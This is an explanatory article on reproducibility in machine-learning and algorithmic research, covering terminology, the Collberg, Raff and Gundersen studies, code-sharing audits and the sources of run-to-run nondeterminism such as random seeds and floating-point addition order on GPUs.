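# Reproducibility in algorithmic and machine-learning research, and what standardised experiment frameworks can and cannot fix

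## What does it mean to repeat, reproduce or replicate a computational result?

Reproducibility, in the broad sense, is the possibility of getting a published scientific result again. In computer science, it is a concern when researchers support a claim with an experiment instead of a proof. Machine learning, which builds programs that learn patterns from data, works mostly this way. So does experimental algorithmics, which runs algorithms on test problems and measures how fast or how well they work. A typical paper in either field reports that a new method performed better than an old one, and anyone who wants to build on the new method has to decide whether to believe that result.

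Computational research has reproducibility problems, although people expected it to be easier to repeat than laboratory work. A programmer can rerun the same program on the same input file, whereas a chemist repeating an experiment may have new glassware and a warmer room. In *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018), a short history of the terms, Plesser writes that early users of digital computers apparently trusted their results because the machines were exact. They paid little attention to bugs, the effects of system software, or how hard it would be to reconstruct a computation a few weeks later. The Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout was one of the first to address the problem, and in 1992 he and Martin Karrenbach wrote optimistically that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert: "a clerk can do it". In *The Recomputation Manifesto* (2013), Gent complained that computer scientists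 rarely replicated experiments, even though computers are good at repetition. *Sustainable computational science* (2017) similarly argues that reliance on code and data should have made the computational sciences immune to reproducibility problems but did not.

By then the word "crisis" was in general use. In a 2016 *Nature* poll of researchers from all the sciences, 52% of the 1,576 respondents saw a significant reproducibility crisis, according to the Norwegian computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen, who argues that artificial intelligence has one too. The poll was a brief online questionnaire, so it mainly measured mood. In February 2018 a *Science* news story, *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis*, attributed the problem to unpublished code and to results that change with training conditions. Several teams have counted how often attempts to reproduce results succeed, but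 their counts are hard to compare because some teams only tried to run the original code and others wrote their own.

### A machine-learning experiment from start to finish

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, uses the classic example of testing which of several programs is best at reading handwritten digits. The researchers ask people to write numbers on paper, scan each digit as a separate image, and tidy the images up, for instance by moving each digit's centre of mass to the middle. They also label each image with the digit the writer meant.

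The researchers then split the images into a training set, from which the program learns, a validation set, used to choose between versions of the program, and a test set, held back until the end. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, advises researchers to use the test set once, on a single finished model. The University of Cambridge's teaching page *Dataset splitting* shows why with a small example. A researcher has 1,000 items, trains on 900 and tests on 100. An existing method scores 68% and the researcher's own method scores 64%. The researcher may be tempted to change a setting and test again. But the gap is only four items, and someone who tries enough settings will probably close it by luck. This is a form of data leakage, in which the model's training or selection uses information that would not be available in real use, making the test score too high.

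These settings are hyperparameters, which the researcher chooses before training and the program does not learn from the data. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the program adjusts itself after each mistake. Training also involves chance, because a neural network usually starts from random internal values and processes the training images in random order. The computer takes both from a random-number generator. The random seed is the number that starts the generator and fixes the sequence it produces.

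During training, the program predicts an image's label, compares the prediction with the correct label, slightly adjusts its internal values and moves on to the next image, often making many passes through the data. The researchers then run it on the test set and compute a score, such as accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. They do the same for a baseline, the existing method they are comparing with the new one. The paper's main claim is usually the difference between the two scores, so a carelessly tuned baseline can make the new method look better than it is.

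The code, data, trained models and settings behind a paper are its artefacts. The experiment also depends on its environment, which consists of software libraries, an operating system and hardware. Gundersen's later essay for the OECD, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, points out that code therefore does not fully describe an experiment.

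### An experiment on an optimisation algorithm

An optimisation algorithm looks for the input that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. In *Where's Ben Nevis?* (2024), the task is to find the highest point in Great Britain from terrain data with 957,174 local optima, places that are higher than everything right around them. The algorithm picks a pair of coordinates and gets back a height. Each query is one function evaluation, and the budget is the number of evaluations that a run may use, though some algorithms overshot it. A run ends when the algorithm finds a height close to that of Ben Nevis or when the budget runs out. It can also end earlier, when a step changes the height or the position by less than a set tolerance.

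Researchers more often use artificial landscapes. In *COCO* (2016), a widely used platform for comparing optimisers, a problem is one particular variant, or instance, of a mathematical function with a fixed number of variables. An algorithm solves the problem when it reaches a target value, and its runtime is the number of evaluations it needed. If it misses the target, the runtime is undefined and known only to exceed the number of evaluations already used. An experimenter can fix the budget of evaluations and compare the quality reached, or fix the target and compare the runtimes, and the two methods may rank different algorithms first.

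The experimental procedure for *COCO* counts the stopping rule, which is easy to overlook, as part of the algorithm, so a team that copies a search method faithfully but stops it differently has tested a different algorithm. Many of these algorithms also make random moves, so a single run is weak evidence. In its tests with several objectives, *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) repeats each configuration 31 times, with at most 10,000 evaluations per run.

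### The ACM's terms, and the swap of 2020

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many of the field's journals and conference proceedings, awards badges to papers whose artefacts or results have passed a check. Its definitions turn on who does the experiment and with what:

- **Repeatability** (same team, same setup): the authors can get their own result again.
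- **Reproducibility** (different team, same setup): an independent group gets the result with the authors' artefacts.
- **Replicability** (different team, different setup): an independent group gets the result with artefacts that it developed itself.

Each full definition includes the phrase "with stated precision". The authors have to say how close counts as the same.

Until 2020 the ACM used "reproduce" and "replicate" with the opposite meanings to today's. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body, had recommended bringing computing into line with other sciences. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) adds that computer science was one of the only fields with the old usage. Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 follow the old definitions, and the ACM did not alter the papers that already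 carried one, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2018 means what "Results Reproduced" means today.

The Graphics Replicability Stamp Initiative, which dates from 2016, also keeps the old usage in its name. It checks whether the authors' own code produces the published results, which is now called reproducibility. *The State of Reproducibility Stamps for Visualization Research Papers* (2024) uses the newer word in its title to avoid adding to the confusion. Usage is looser still outside the ACM. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents thought they could tell the three terms apart. *PRIMAD-LID* (Aloqalaa, Soiland-Reyes and Goble, 2026) quotes the US National Academies' definitions, which tie replicability to new data rather than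 new code, but in practice the word is used for both.

"Same setup" also leaves open whether the second team uses the same random seed. In *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021) address this by separating random factors from fixed ones. For a random factor, such as the seed, the experimenter samples a few values and intends the claim to hold for the rest. For a fixed factor, such as the budget or a hand-picked test problem, the experiment supports the claim only at the values tried. In their scheme, a repeatability study keeps the original seeds, a reproducibility study draws new ones, and a replicability study also replaces the artefacts. Changing the fixed factors is a further step, which they call generalisability.

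### Gundersen's levels and degrees

Gundersen's own definition is broader. For him an experiment is reproducible if other researchers, working from whatever documentation the original team shared, can carry it out and reach the same conclusions. This takes in both reproducibility and replicability in the ACM's sense. To say which one is at issue, Gundersen asks what the second team had to work from:

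| Level | Material the second team uses |
|---|---|
| R1 Description | Text only |
| R2 Code | Text and code |
| R3 Data | Text and data |
| R4 Experiment | Text, code and data |

R4 is the easiest to carry out and R1 the hardest, but success at R1 is stronger evidence for the result. Agreement at R4 holds for one piece of code on one dataset, and Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) note in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* that an error in either carries over to the repeated experiment. At R1, a team has only the text and must write new code and often collect new data, so agreement suggests that the result does not depend on the original code or data. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) uses an earlier three-level scheme numbered in the opposite direction, with R1 for the complete experiment and R3 for the method alone.

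He then asks how closely the two results agree. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the raw output is the same, as when a program sorting photographs of cats and dogs gives every photograph the same label as before. It is analysis reproducible if some labels differ but the same analysis, such as a statistical test, leads to the same conclusion. It is interpretation reproducible if a different analysis still leads to that conclusion. The two scales combine into labels such as OR4, which means identical output from the original code and data, and IR1, which means the same conclusion reached from the text alone.

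### One claim, tested at every level

A hypothetical paper claims that method A beats method B by 0.5 percentage points. In a single run of each method on 10,000 test images, A labels 91.2% correctly and B labels 90.7%, a difference of 50 images.

| Check | What the team does | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The authors rerun their code with the same seed on the same machine | 91.2 and 90.7 again | Other scores: something in the setup varies, and the authors don't know what |
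| Reproducibility | Another team runs the authors' code and data with 20 new seeds | A leads by about 0.5 on average, and in nearly every run | The average lead is near zero: the published seed was lucky |
| Replicability | Another team writes both methods from the description | A leads by a similar margin, even if both scores move | B draws level or wins |
| Generalisability | A team tries other datasets | A still leads | B wins there: the claim holds for the original images and no further |

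The repeatability check provides almost no evidence about whether A is the better method. A bug that inflates A's score will inflate it on every rerun. Gundersen dismisses even a different team running the same program on the same hardware as someone else pushing a button. That seems right about the evidence, but it understates how useful these easy checks are when something goes wrong. Suppose that B wins in the replication. The claim may be false, the second team may have made a mistake, or the paper may have left out a setting that A needs. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend working backwards from such a failure, returning first to the original test problems and settings, then to the original code, and finally, if possible, to the original seeds. The step at which the published numbers reappear shows where the difference came from.

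Desai and colleagues propose more simply that when studies conflict, the more independent one should generally take precedence. This seems too hasty for a gap of 50 images in 10,000, because a replicating team could erase that gap by tuning B slightly more than A, without learning anything about the original experiment.

The definitions can also disagree about the same outcome. Suppose the replication finds A ahead by 0.2 points instead of the original 0.5. Under the ACM's definition, this confirms the result only if 0.2 lies within the precision the authors stated, and nobody can tell if they reported only "0.5". Under Gundersen's, the replication succeeds if the original conclusion was "A is better than B", because only the conclusion has to hold. Outcome reproducibility would be stricter than either, because both programs would have to give each of the 10,000 images the same label as before,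 which no one should expect from newly written code.

### The four kinds of experiment framework

Much of the technical work to make such checks easier has gone into experiment frameworks, shared software that runs, records or compares experiments in a standard way. An experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases, logs the settings, code version and results of each run. An experiment platform hosts or packages an experiment so that others can rerun it, for example inside the virtual machines (complete simulated computers) that *The Recomputation Manifesto* called for. A method library, such as scikit-learn, collects many published methods behind one interface, so researchers can swap one for another with small code changes. An evaluation harness, such as the software in COCO, runs models or algorithms on fixed tasks and computes their scores. The harness and its tasks together form a benchmark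 suite.

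## How much published research can be reproduced?

Estimates of the share of published results that others can reproduce range from about 25% to nearly 90%, largely because the researchers who made them attempted very different things.

### Finding the code and building it

The minimum test is whether the code exists and can be built into a working program. Collberg and Proebsting (2016) applied this test in *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* after trying to examine a security paper whose conclusions they thought they could refute. The paper's authors did not answer a request for their software. Collberg and Proebsting then tried to reimplement the algorithms, but the paper left a variable undefined. They filed a request under the state's open-records law, and the university replied that it could not locate the source code and would charge $2,263.66 to search for the authors' emails.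 Collberg and Proebsting gave up on the paper and set out to learn how typical it was.

Collberg, Proebsting and Warren took 601 papers, mostly from 2012, from eight ACM conferences and five journals. They dropped papers whose results did not rest on code or needed unusual hardware, and some others to avoid emailing the same authors twice. This left 402, according to the technical report behind their article, *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (2015). Student assistants looked for the code in each paper and on the web, then emailed the authors. The researchers counted code that arrived after more than two months as unavailable. One assistant had 30 minutes to build the program, that is, to compile it and install whatever it depends on. If that failed, another assistant could take as long as necessary.

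The assistants built the code for 130 of the 402 papers tested (32.3%) within 30 minutes, and for 194 (48.3%) in the end. The total rises to 217 (54.0%) if it includes programs that the assistants could not build but whose authors said they should build with reasonable effort. As shares of all 601 papers, the three figures would be 22%, 32% and 36%, but that would count the 199 untested papers as failures. Collberg and Proebsting call their measure "weak repeatability", although in the ACM's terms it is a first step towards reproducibility. They did not check whether any program gave the published numbers.

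Whether a program builds also depends on who tries to build it. Volunteers rechecked an early version of the results for Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*. Of 113 programs on the list of failures, they got 34 to build and confirmed two as failures. The volunteers chose what to recheck, often after somebody had disputed the verdict, so their success rate is weak evidence about the other 77. They also confirmed only one of the reported successes, so programs wrongly reported as building may have gone unnoticed.

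Authors who could not supply their code gave mostly mundane reasons, such as a company owning the program, three disks crashing at once, or the departure of the only student who knew how to run the system. Some had never meant to release their code. Public code may also differ from the version used for the paper. Of the 177 authors who answered a question about this, 83.1% said the two were the same, and 4.5% said they could no longer provide the version used for the paper.

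### Rewriting 255 algorithms without the authors' code

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried between 2012 and 2017 to implement the algorithms in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. He calls this "independent reproducibility", which the ACM calls replicability. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

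Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For a claimed 700-fold speed-up, he accepted a 300-fold one, because speed-ups depend heavily on how efficiently both the old and new methods were programmed. When a paper ranked its algorithm against others, about 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted scores within 10% of the published ones. That margin is generous, since a claimed accuracy of 91.2% could count as confirmed if his code reached only 83%.

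Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which of them went with success. Ten did, at the usual 5% significance level. These are some of the counts:

| Feature | Papers replicated |
|---|---|
| Raff needed one reading to implement the method | 45 of 45 |
| Raff needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Hyperparameters, or the way of choosing them, given | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| Hyperparameters not given | 21 of 55 (38%) |
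| Mainly empirical paper | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| Mainly theoretical paper | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| Experiments need a computer cluster | 0 of 10 |
| Authors' code public (no significant difference) | 92 of 136 (68%) |
| Authors' code not public | 70 of 119 (59%) |

The number of readings is strongly associated with replication, but it partly measures the outcome itself, because Raff would naturally reread a paper that was hard to replicate. The hyperparameter figures are better evidence, because anyone can check whether a paper lists its settings. Papers with more tables were also replicated more often, perhaps because tables give exact numbers to aim at, while papers with more equations per page were replicated less often. Pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, helped only when it was detailed. Raff replicated 23 of 57 papers that gave a terse list of steps, compared with 58 of 79 that gave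 no pseudocode.

Public code made no significant difference, but Raff never looked at the code. His comparison therefore only tests whether authors who release code also write clearer papers.

Raff emailed authors about 50 of the papers he tried to replicate. He replicated 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply, but only one of the other 24. The replies probably helped him replicate some papers, but authors who reply may also write more careful papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. The papers he asked about were also harder than the rest. He replicated 46% of them, compared with 68% of the 205 whose authors he did not contact.

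All of this comes from one programmer, and many of the papers describe well-known algorithms that he wanted for his own software library. For some, he could use lecture notes. He replicated 27 of 28 deep-learning papers and none of the six on Bayesian methods, but he warns against reading much into this because he is not an expert in every topic. He also set no time limit, and one paper took him four and a half years, on and off.

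### Thirty highly cited papers, with and without code

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (AAAI 2025), compared how much a team can reproduce with and without the original code. In 2018, they chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They rejected eight of the 30 for needing closed data or special hardware. Of the other 22, seven had public code and data (R4 on Gundersen's scale) and 15 had only public data (R3).

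The team spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each paper. Unlike Raff, they contacted no authors, because they believed the documentation should contain everything necessary. They counted one method run on one dataset as one experiment. An experiment agreed with the original if it gave identical output or led to the same conclusion. They called a paper a full success if all the experiments they completed agreed with the original, and a partial success if only some did.

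| Outcome | Code and data | Data only |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 5 | 1 |
| Partial success | 1 | 4 |
| Every completed experiment disagreed | 1 | 5 |
| No experiment completed | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **15** |

The reproduction rates of 86% for papers with code and data (6 of 7) and 33% for papers with data only (5 of 15) count both full and partial successes. One paper on an optimisation algorithm counts towards the 33% although the team completed only about eight of its 68 experiments, of which one agreed with the published results and seven did not. One paper with code was rated a full success on the basis of a single experiment out of ten. The team completed every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, and none of those three had public code.

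With so few papers, the percentages are rough. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a count reasonably well. For small samples a common choice is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of papers and z is 1.96. For 6 of 7 this gives 0.731 ± 0.244, or 49 to 97%. For 5 of 15 it gives 0.367 ± 0.216, or 15 to 58%. The intervals overlap a little, and Fisher's exact test, which asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, gives about 6%. The evidence is stronger for full successes alone, 5 of 7 against 1 of 15, where the same test gives about 0.4%. So code probably does make a large difference, but nobody should lean on the exact figure of 86%.

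Some of that difference comes from the time limit. Without the original code, the team spent its 40 hours programming, and it ran out of time on three of the five data-only papers for which it completed no experiment. The other two articles did not contain enough information. None of these five attempts is evidence that the original result was wrong.

### Twenty kinds of problem

Gundersen and colleagues recorded 69 problems of 20 types. The right-hand column below counts the affected papers that ended as a failure or without a result. Half of the 22 papers ended that way, so a type of problem that made no difference should appear about equally often in those papers and in the rest.

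| Source | Problem | Papers affected | Not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code for the method but not for the experiments | 5 | 1 |
| Code | Part of the method missing | 1 | 0 |
| Code | Poor documentation | 1 | 0 |
| Code | Experiment setup missing or different from the article | 2 | 0 |
| Code | Unclear which version produced the results | 3 | 0 |
| Code | Only a compiled program, which nobody can inspect | 2 | 2 |
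| Code | No random seed or generator given | 4 | 0 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the method | 5 | 3 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the experiment | 7 | 5 |
| Article | Ambiguous description of the implementation | 12 | 7 |
| Article | Several options for a step, with no indication of which | 2 | 1 |
| Article | Hyperparameters online differ from those used | 1 | 0 |
| Article | Settings or hyperparameters missing | 6 | 2 |
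| Article | An error in the article | 1 | 0 |
| Data | Dataset online differs from the one described | 5 | 5 |
| Data | Unspecified subset of a dataset | 1 | 1 |
| Data | Processed version of the data not public | 4 | 3 |
| Data | No description of the training, validation and test split | 4 | 4 |
| Results | Presentation makes comparison hard | 2 | 1 |
| Resources | No access to the necessary hardware or software | 1 | 1 |

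Thirteen of the 14 data problems occurred in papers that Gundersen and colleagues could not reproduce, compared with 18 of the 34 problems with the article and three of the 18 with the code. The team concludes that authors should above all document their data, and that badly documented or incomplete code does little harm as long as they share it.

The advice about data is sensible, because a team that has the wrong version of a dataset, or doesn't know which images the authors held back for testing, is running a different experiment. The conclusion about code is weaker than it looks. Most of the code problems can only arise when authors have released code, and the team reproduced six of the seven papers with public code at least in part. The table therefore mostly compares messy code with no code. Testing whether tidy code does better than messy code would require many more than seven papers,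 and more than one failure among them. The same bias probably exaggerates the effect of data problems, because a team that has the original program can often recover a missing data split from it.

Gundersen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict each paper's outcome from its problems, and it classified 91% of the papers correctly. But the model had 20 inputs for only 22 papers and no separate test set, so it could have fitted almost any pattern of outcomes. One of its strongest predictors of success was a missing random seed, which almost certainly doesn't make a paper easier to reproduce.

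The list could also be misleading about missing hyperparameters. Gundersen and colleagues reproduced four of the six papers with this problem, so they found no link with failure, but Raff found a strong link in a sample of 255 papers. Raff's result deserves more weight here because his sample is much larger and he could not look up the settings in the authors' code.

### Audits that only look

Other researchers have covered far more papers by inspecting them without running anything. In 2018 Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo examined 400 papers from two AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and estimated from the documentation that 26% were reproducible. Raff objects that they defined reproducibility by features such as public data, without knowing whether those features matter. His own results support this objection in the case of public data. He replicated 138 of the 213 papers with public data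 (65%) and 24 of the 41 without (59%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Two recent audits are more careful about what they count. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 on using language models for programming tasks, along with the code and data behind them. They looked for "smells", a programmer's word for signs of likely trouble:

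- 35.9% of the papers had access or legal problems, such as restrictive licences or reliance on a proprietary model.
- 35.5% had missing, inaccessible or incomplete code.
- 32.2% did not pin down the versions of models, datasets or software.
- 21.1% did not describe the environment fully.

Only 85 papers (13.3%) had no smell, but the other 87% would not necessarily fail. A study of a commercial model that researchers can only query over the internet has an access problem even if its authors documented every setting. Code problems fell from 44.1% of papers in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025, while version problems rose from none of the seven papers in 2020 to 40.8% in 2025. These changes may partly reflect the sample, because the later papers are mainly from three leading conferences and the earlier ones are from a much wider mix.

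Few medical prediction studies share their code. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) examined papers on models that estimate, for example, a patient's risk of developing a disease. They used the language model GPT-5.2 to screen papers citing TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI, two reporting guidelines for such models, and checked its results against 500 articles that two people had labelled. Of 3,967 eligible papers, 482 (12.2%) shared code or stated that it was available. The share was 15.8% in 2025. Rates varied widely between journals. Ten of 14 papers in *Nature Communications* shared code, while 17 of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the sample had no papers that shared it.

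The team could download 380 repositories containing code. About four in five had a README file, the usual introduction to a repository, but only 37.6% listed the other software the code needs, and 21.6% gave version numbers for it. 37.1% included some data, or at least a sample. Of the 286 repositories whose programs involve chance, 64.3% fixed the random seed.

When the study came out in *Nature Medicine*, its first author's employer, the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said in a press release that shared code was "rarely reproducible". OncLive carried the release as *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026). Sounack and colleagues ran none of the code, so that claim goes too far. MIT's news story, *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code* (Bwiza Gihana Deborah, 2026), more accurately reports that public code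 often lacks the documentation people need to reuse it.

### Why nobody should average these rates

| Study | Papers | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collberg and Proebsting | 402 | The program builds, with no time limit | 48.3% |
| Raff | 255 | New code confirms at least 75% of the claims | 63.5% |
| Gundersen and colleagues, code and data | 7 | At least one experiment agrees within 40 hours | 86% |
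| Gundersen and colleagues, data only | 15 | At least one experiment agrees within 40 hours | 33% |
| Siddiq and colleagues | 640 | Inspection finds no problem | 13.3% |
| Sounack and colleagues | 3,967 | The authors share code | 12.2% |

Averaging these numbers would not give a meaningful reproducibility rate, because the studies applied different tests to different samples of papers. A program can build and still give the wrong answer. Raff replicated 70 papers whose authors had released no code, all of which would fail an audit of code sharing. He picked papers that interested him, while Gundersen and colleagues picked famous ones, a choice they think may have raised their success rate.

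Even within one study, the reproduction rate depends on which papers and outcomes are counted. Gundersen and colleagues' overall rate is 50% if partial successes count and the eight rejected papers are left out, but 20% if only full successes count and all 30 papers are included. Rates can also differ between attempts of the same kind. Gundersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Arvan, Pina and Parde had the code and data for eight papers on language processing and reproduced 25% of them.

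Later papers also misreport some of these figures. Gundersen and colleagues write that Collberg and Proebsting repeated 32% of the studies they examined by executing the experiments, but Collberg and Proebsting only built the programs. Gundersen and colleagues also write that Raff's success rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted authors. But 84% is roughly his success rate on just the 26 papers whose authors replied, and the 63.5% already includes those successes.

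A better estimate would need a random sample of papers, with several teams trying to reproduce each one both with and without the code. This was hard to do when people did all the work, because each paper could take up to 40 hours, but AI agents began reproducing papers in large numbers in 2026.

### Is it a crisis?

Siddiq and colleagues use the term "reproducibility crisis" in their paper's subtitle. The main argument that there is a crisis is that outsiders can check so little of the research. Most clinical prediction papers are published without code, although such models inform decisions about patients. Gundersen and colleagues say that experiments on large companies' language models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently when neither the code nor the training data is public.

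Raff is more doubtful that there is a crisis. A crisis is usually recent, but in his sample a paper's year of publication was unrelated to whether he could replicate it. He writes that one could conclude either that there is no crisis or that one has been going on for decades. When he failed to replicate a paper, he rarely suspected that the result was false and usually blamed an ambiguous explanation, a missing step or an unreported setting.

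His data cannot settle the question for current research, because his sample stops at 2017 and most of its papers date from 2000 or later. But no study here shows a decline in how often attempts succeed, and a later estimate has reproducibility rising from 28% to 64%. "Crisis" therefore seems the wrong word if it implies that things suddenly got worse, or that most published results are false. There is much better evidence for an old and persistent problem, which is that authors often leave out what others need to check their work. Collberg and Proebsting attribute this to incentives, since researchers gain little professional credit for preparing their code for strangers or repeating someone else's experiment.

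## Why do two runs of the same program give different results?

Researchers who rerun a program with the original code, data and settings may still get different numbers from the published ones, even if they wrote the program themselves. Differences between runs of the same program on the same input are called nondeterminism. Programmers introduce some of it deliberately, because a little randomness helps a neural network learn, and a random seed controls that part. The rest is mostly a side effect of fast arithmetic on parallel hardware, which a seed does not control.

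### What a seed controls

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists four common uses of chance in training. The network's weights, the values that training adjusts, start out random because neurons that started alike would all learn the same thing. The program shuffles the training examples and feeds them to the network in batches. Many networks use dropout, which sets random parts of a layer's input to zero. Data augmentation makes random changes to the examples, such as flipping an image, to vary what the network sees.

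All four take their random numbers from a generator, so the same seed gives the same weights, order, dropout and changes every time. But one program may use several generators. Pham and colleagues set four seeds to fix everything in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library: two for the Python language, one for the numerical library NumPy and one for TensorFlow itself. Changing the code can also change the result. If a programmer adds one extra random call near the start, every later number shifts, and the same seed produces a different network.

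Fixing the seed makes a result easier to repeat, but Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023) warn in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* that it does not make the result more robust.

### What a seed does not control

Most machine learning runs on GPUs, graphics processors that carry out thousands of small calculations at once, each in its own thread. Sometimes many threads have to add their results to the same total. The hardware makes them take turns but doesn't fix the order, so the thread that finishes first goes first.

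In exact arithmetic the order would make no difference. Computers, however, store most fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The usual 32-bit format has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

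(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry benchmark of training speed, attributes such differences to "non-commutative" addition. The correct term is "non-associative", because in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c), while a + b equals b + a.

The differences are usually tiny. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He adds up the same eight numbers 10,000 times, each time in a random order. The exact total is zero, but he gets 102 different answers, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of it.

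A second cause is the automatic choice of numerical routines. NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which most GPU programs use for neural networks, contains several routines for the same operation. By default, TensorFlow and similar libraries time them at the first call and keep the fastest. The fastest routine can differ from run to run, which can change how the additions are grouped.

Data loading can also change the order of the examples. If several processes prepare examples in parallel, the examples may reach the network in the order the processes finish, even though the seed fixed the shuffle.

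These three causes can all make runs differ on a single machine. A different processor, driver or library version may also group the additions differently, so two computers can give different results even if each gives the same result on every run. *The Challenge of Reproducible ML* (Rivera-Landos, Khomh and Nikanjam, 2021) therefore treats versioning as a root cause separate from randomness and floating-point operations.

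### How training amplifies a rounding error

Training can magnify an error in the eighth digit because each adjustment depends on the weights left by the previous one. If two runs differ in the last digit of one weight after the first step, their predictions will differ slightly at the second, and so will their adjustments to many weights. After thousands of steps, the two networks may be quite different.

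*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared repeated runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Five fully deterministic runs gave learning curves that overlapped exactly. When the GPU was the only source of nondeterminism, the runs started with identical networks and stayed close at first, then drifted apart. Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to small differences between runs because a program that acts differently also sees different data afterwards.

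The size of the initial difference between two runs seems to matter surprisingly little. Summers and Dinneen's *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that nondeterminism in libraries such as cuDNN can make results vary as much as starting from entirely different weights does. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) summarises their work as showing that all sources of nondeterminism have similar effects.

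*Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) provides similar evidence. It compares 50 trainings of an image classifier with the same seed and 50 with different seeds. The standard deviation of the results, a measure of their spread, was 74 to 87% as large with the same seed as with different seeds. The paper concludes that the GPU causes around 80% of the spread and the other sources much less, but standard deviations cannot be divided into shares that way. A better reading is that either the GPU or the seed can produce most of the spread by itself, so runs that begin a rounding error apart end up almost as far apart as runs that begin with different weights.

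### Sixteen identical runs

Pham and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem, on the image classifiers of the time. They trained six networks with various combinations of library versions, always on the same machine, in 144 sets of 16 identical runs. The 2,304 runs took 4,838 hours of GPU time. They let the random seeds vary in 66 of the sets and fixed them in the other 78, so any differences between runs within those 78 sets had to come from the libraries and hardware.

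The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 16 runs, in percentage points, for the set with the largest gap.

| Network | Images | Seeds free | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | Handwritten digits | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | Handwritten digits | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | Handwritten digits | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | Objects, 10 classes | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | Objects, 10 classes | 2.1 | 1.9 |
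| WRN-28-10 | Objects, 100 classes | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Sixteen runs of LeNet5 without fixed random seeds scored between 8.6% and 99.0%, a gap of 90.4 points. Four of them hardly learned anything because they started from bad random weights. With fixed seeds, the gap shrank to 1.2 points. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley quote the wider range in their review without mentioning that the seeds were not fixed.

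Fixing the seeds made no clear difference for the three larger networks. The 16 fixed-seed runs of WRN-28-10 scored between 77.3% and 80.2%. That 2.9-point gap was the widest among 11 combinations of library versions. The narrowest was 1.6 points, twice the 0.8-point improvement that other researchers had reported over this network.

Accuracy on single classes varied much more. One of those 16 networks recognised 19 of the 21 camels in the test set (90.5%), and another recognised eight (38.1%). That is a small sample, and camels were the most extreme of the 100 classes. Still, someone who cares about one class, such as pedestrians in front of a car, can't rely on a stable overall score.

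Few people in the field knew about this. In February 2020, Pham and colleagues emailed 19,333 contributors to deep-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and got 901 valid replies. Of those who replied, 83.8% either expected fixed-seed runs to be deterministic or were unsure, and only 10.4% expected a gap of 2 points or more. Only about one in twenty people replied, so the exact percentages may be off, but experience with deep learning made no difference to the answers. The team also read 225 recent papers that involved training deep-learning systems, and only 19.5% used several identical runs to measure the variation.

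### Other tasks, versions and machines

The same thing happens outside image recognition. *Passport* (2022) describes a system that learns to write computer-checked proofs. Its developers trained one version 20 times, and the success rates fell within 0.4 percentage points (38 theorems) of each other, but the networks differed much more in which theorems they could prove. The developers took months to trace the variation to the hardware and the software framework, partly because some of the causes were undocumented.

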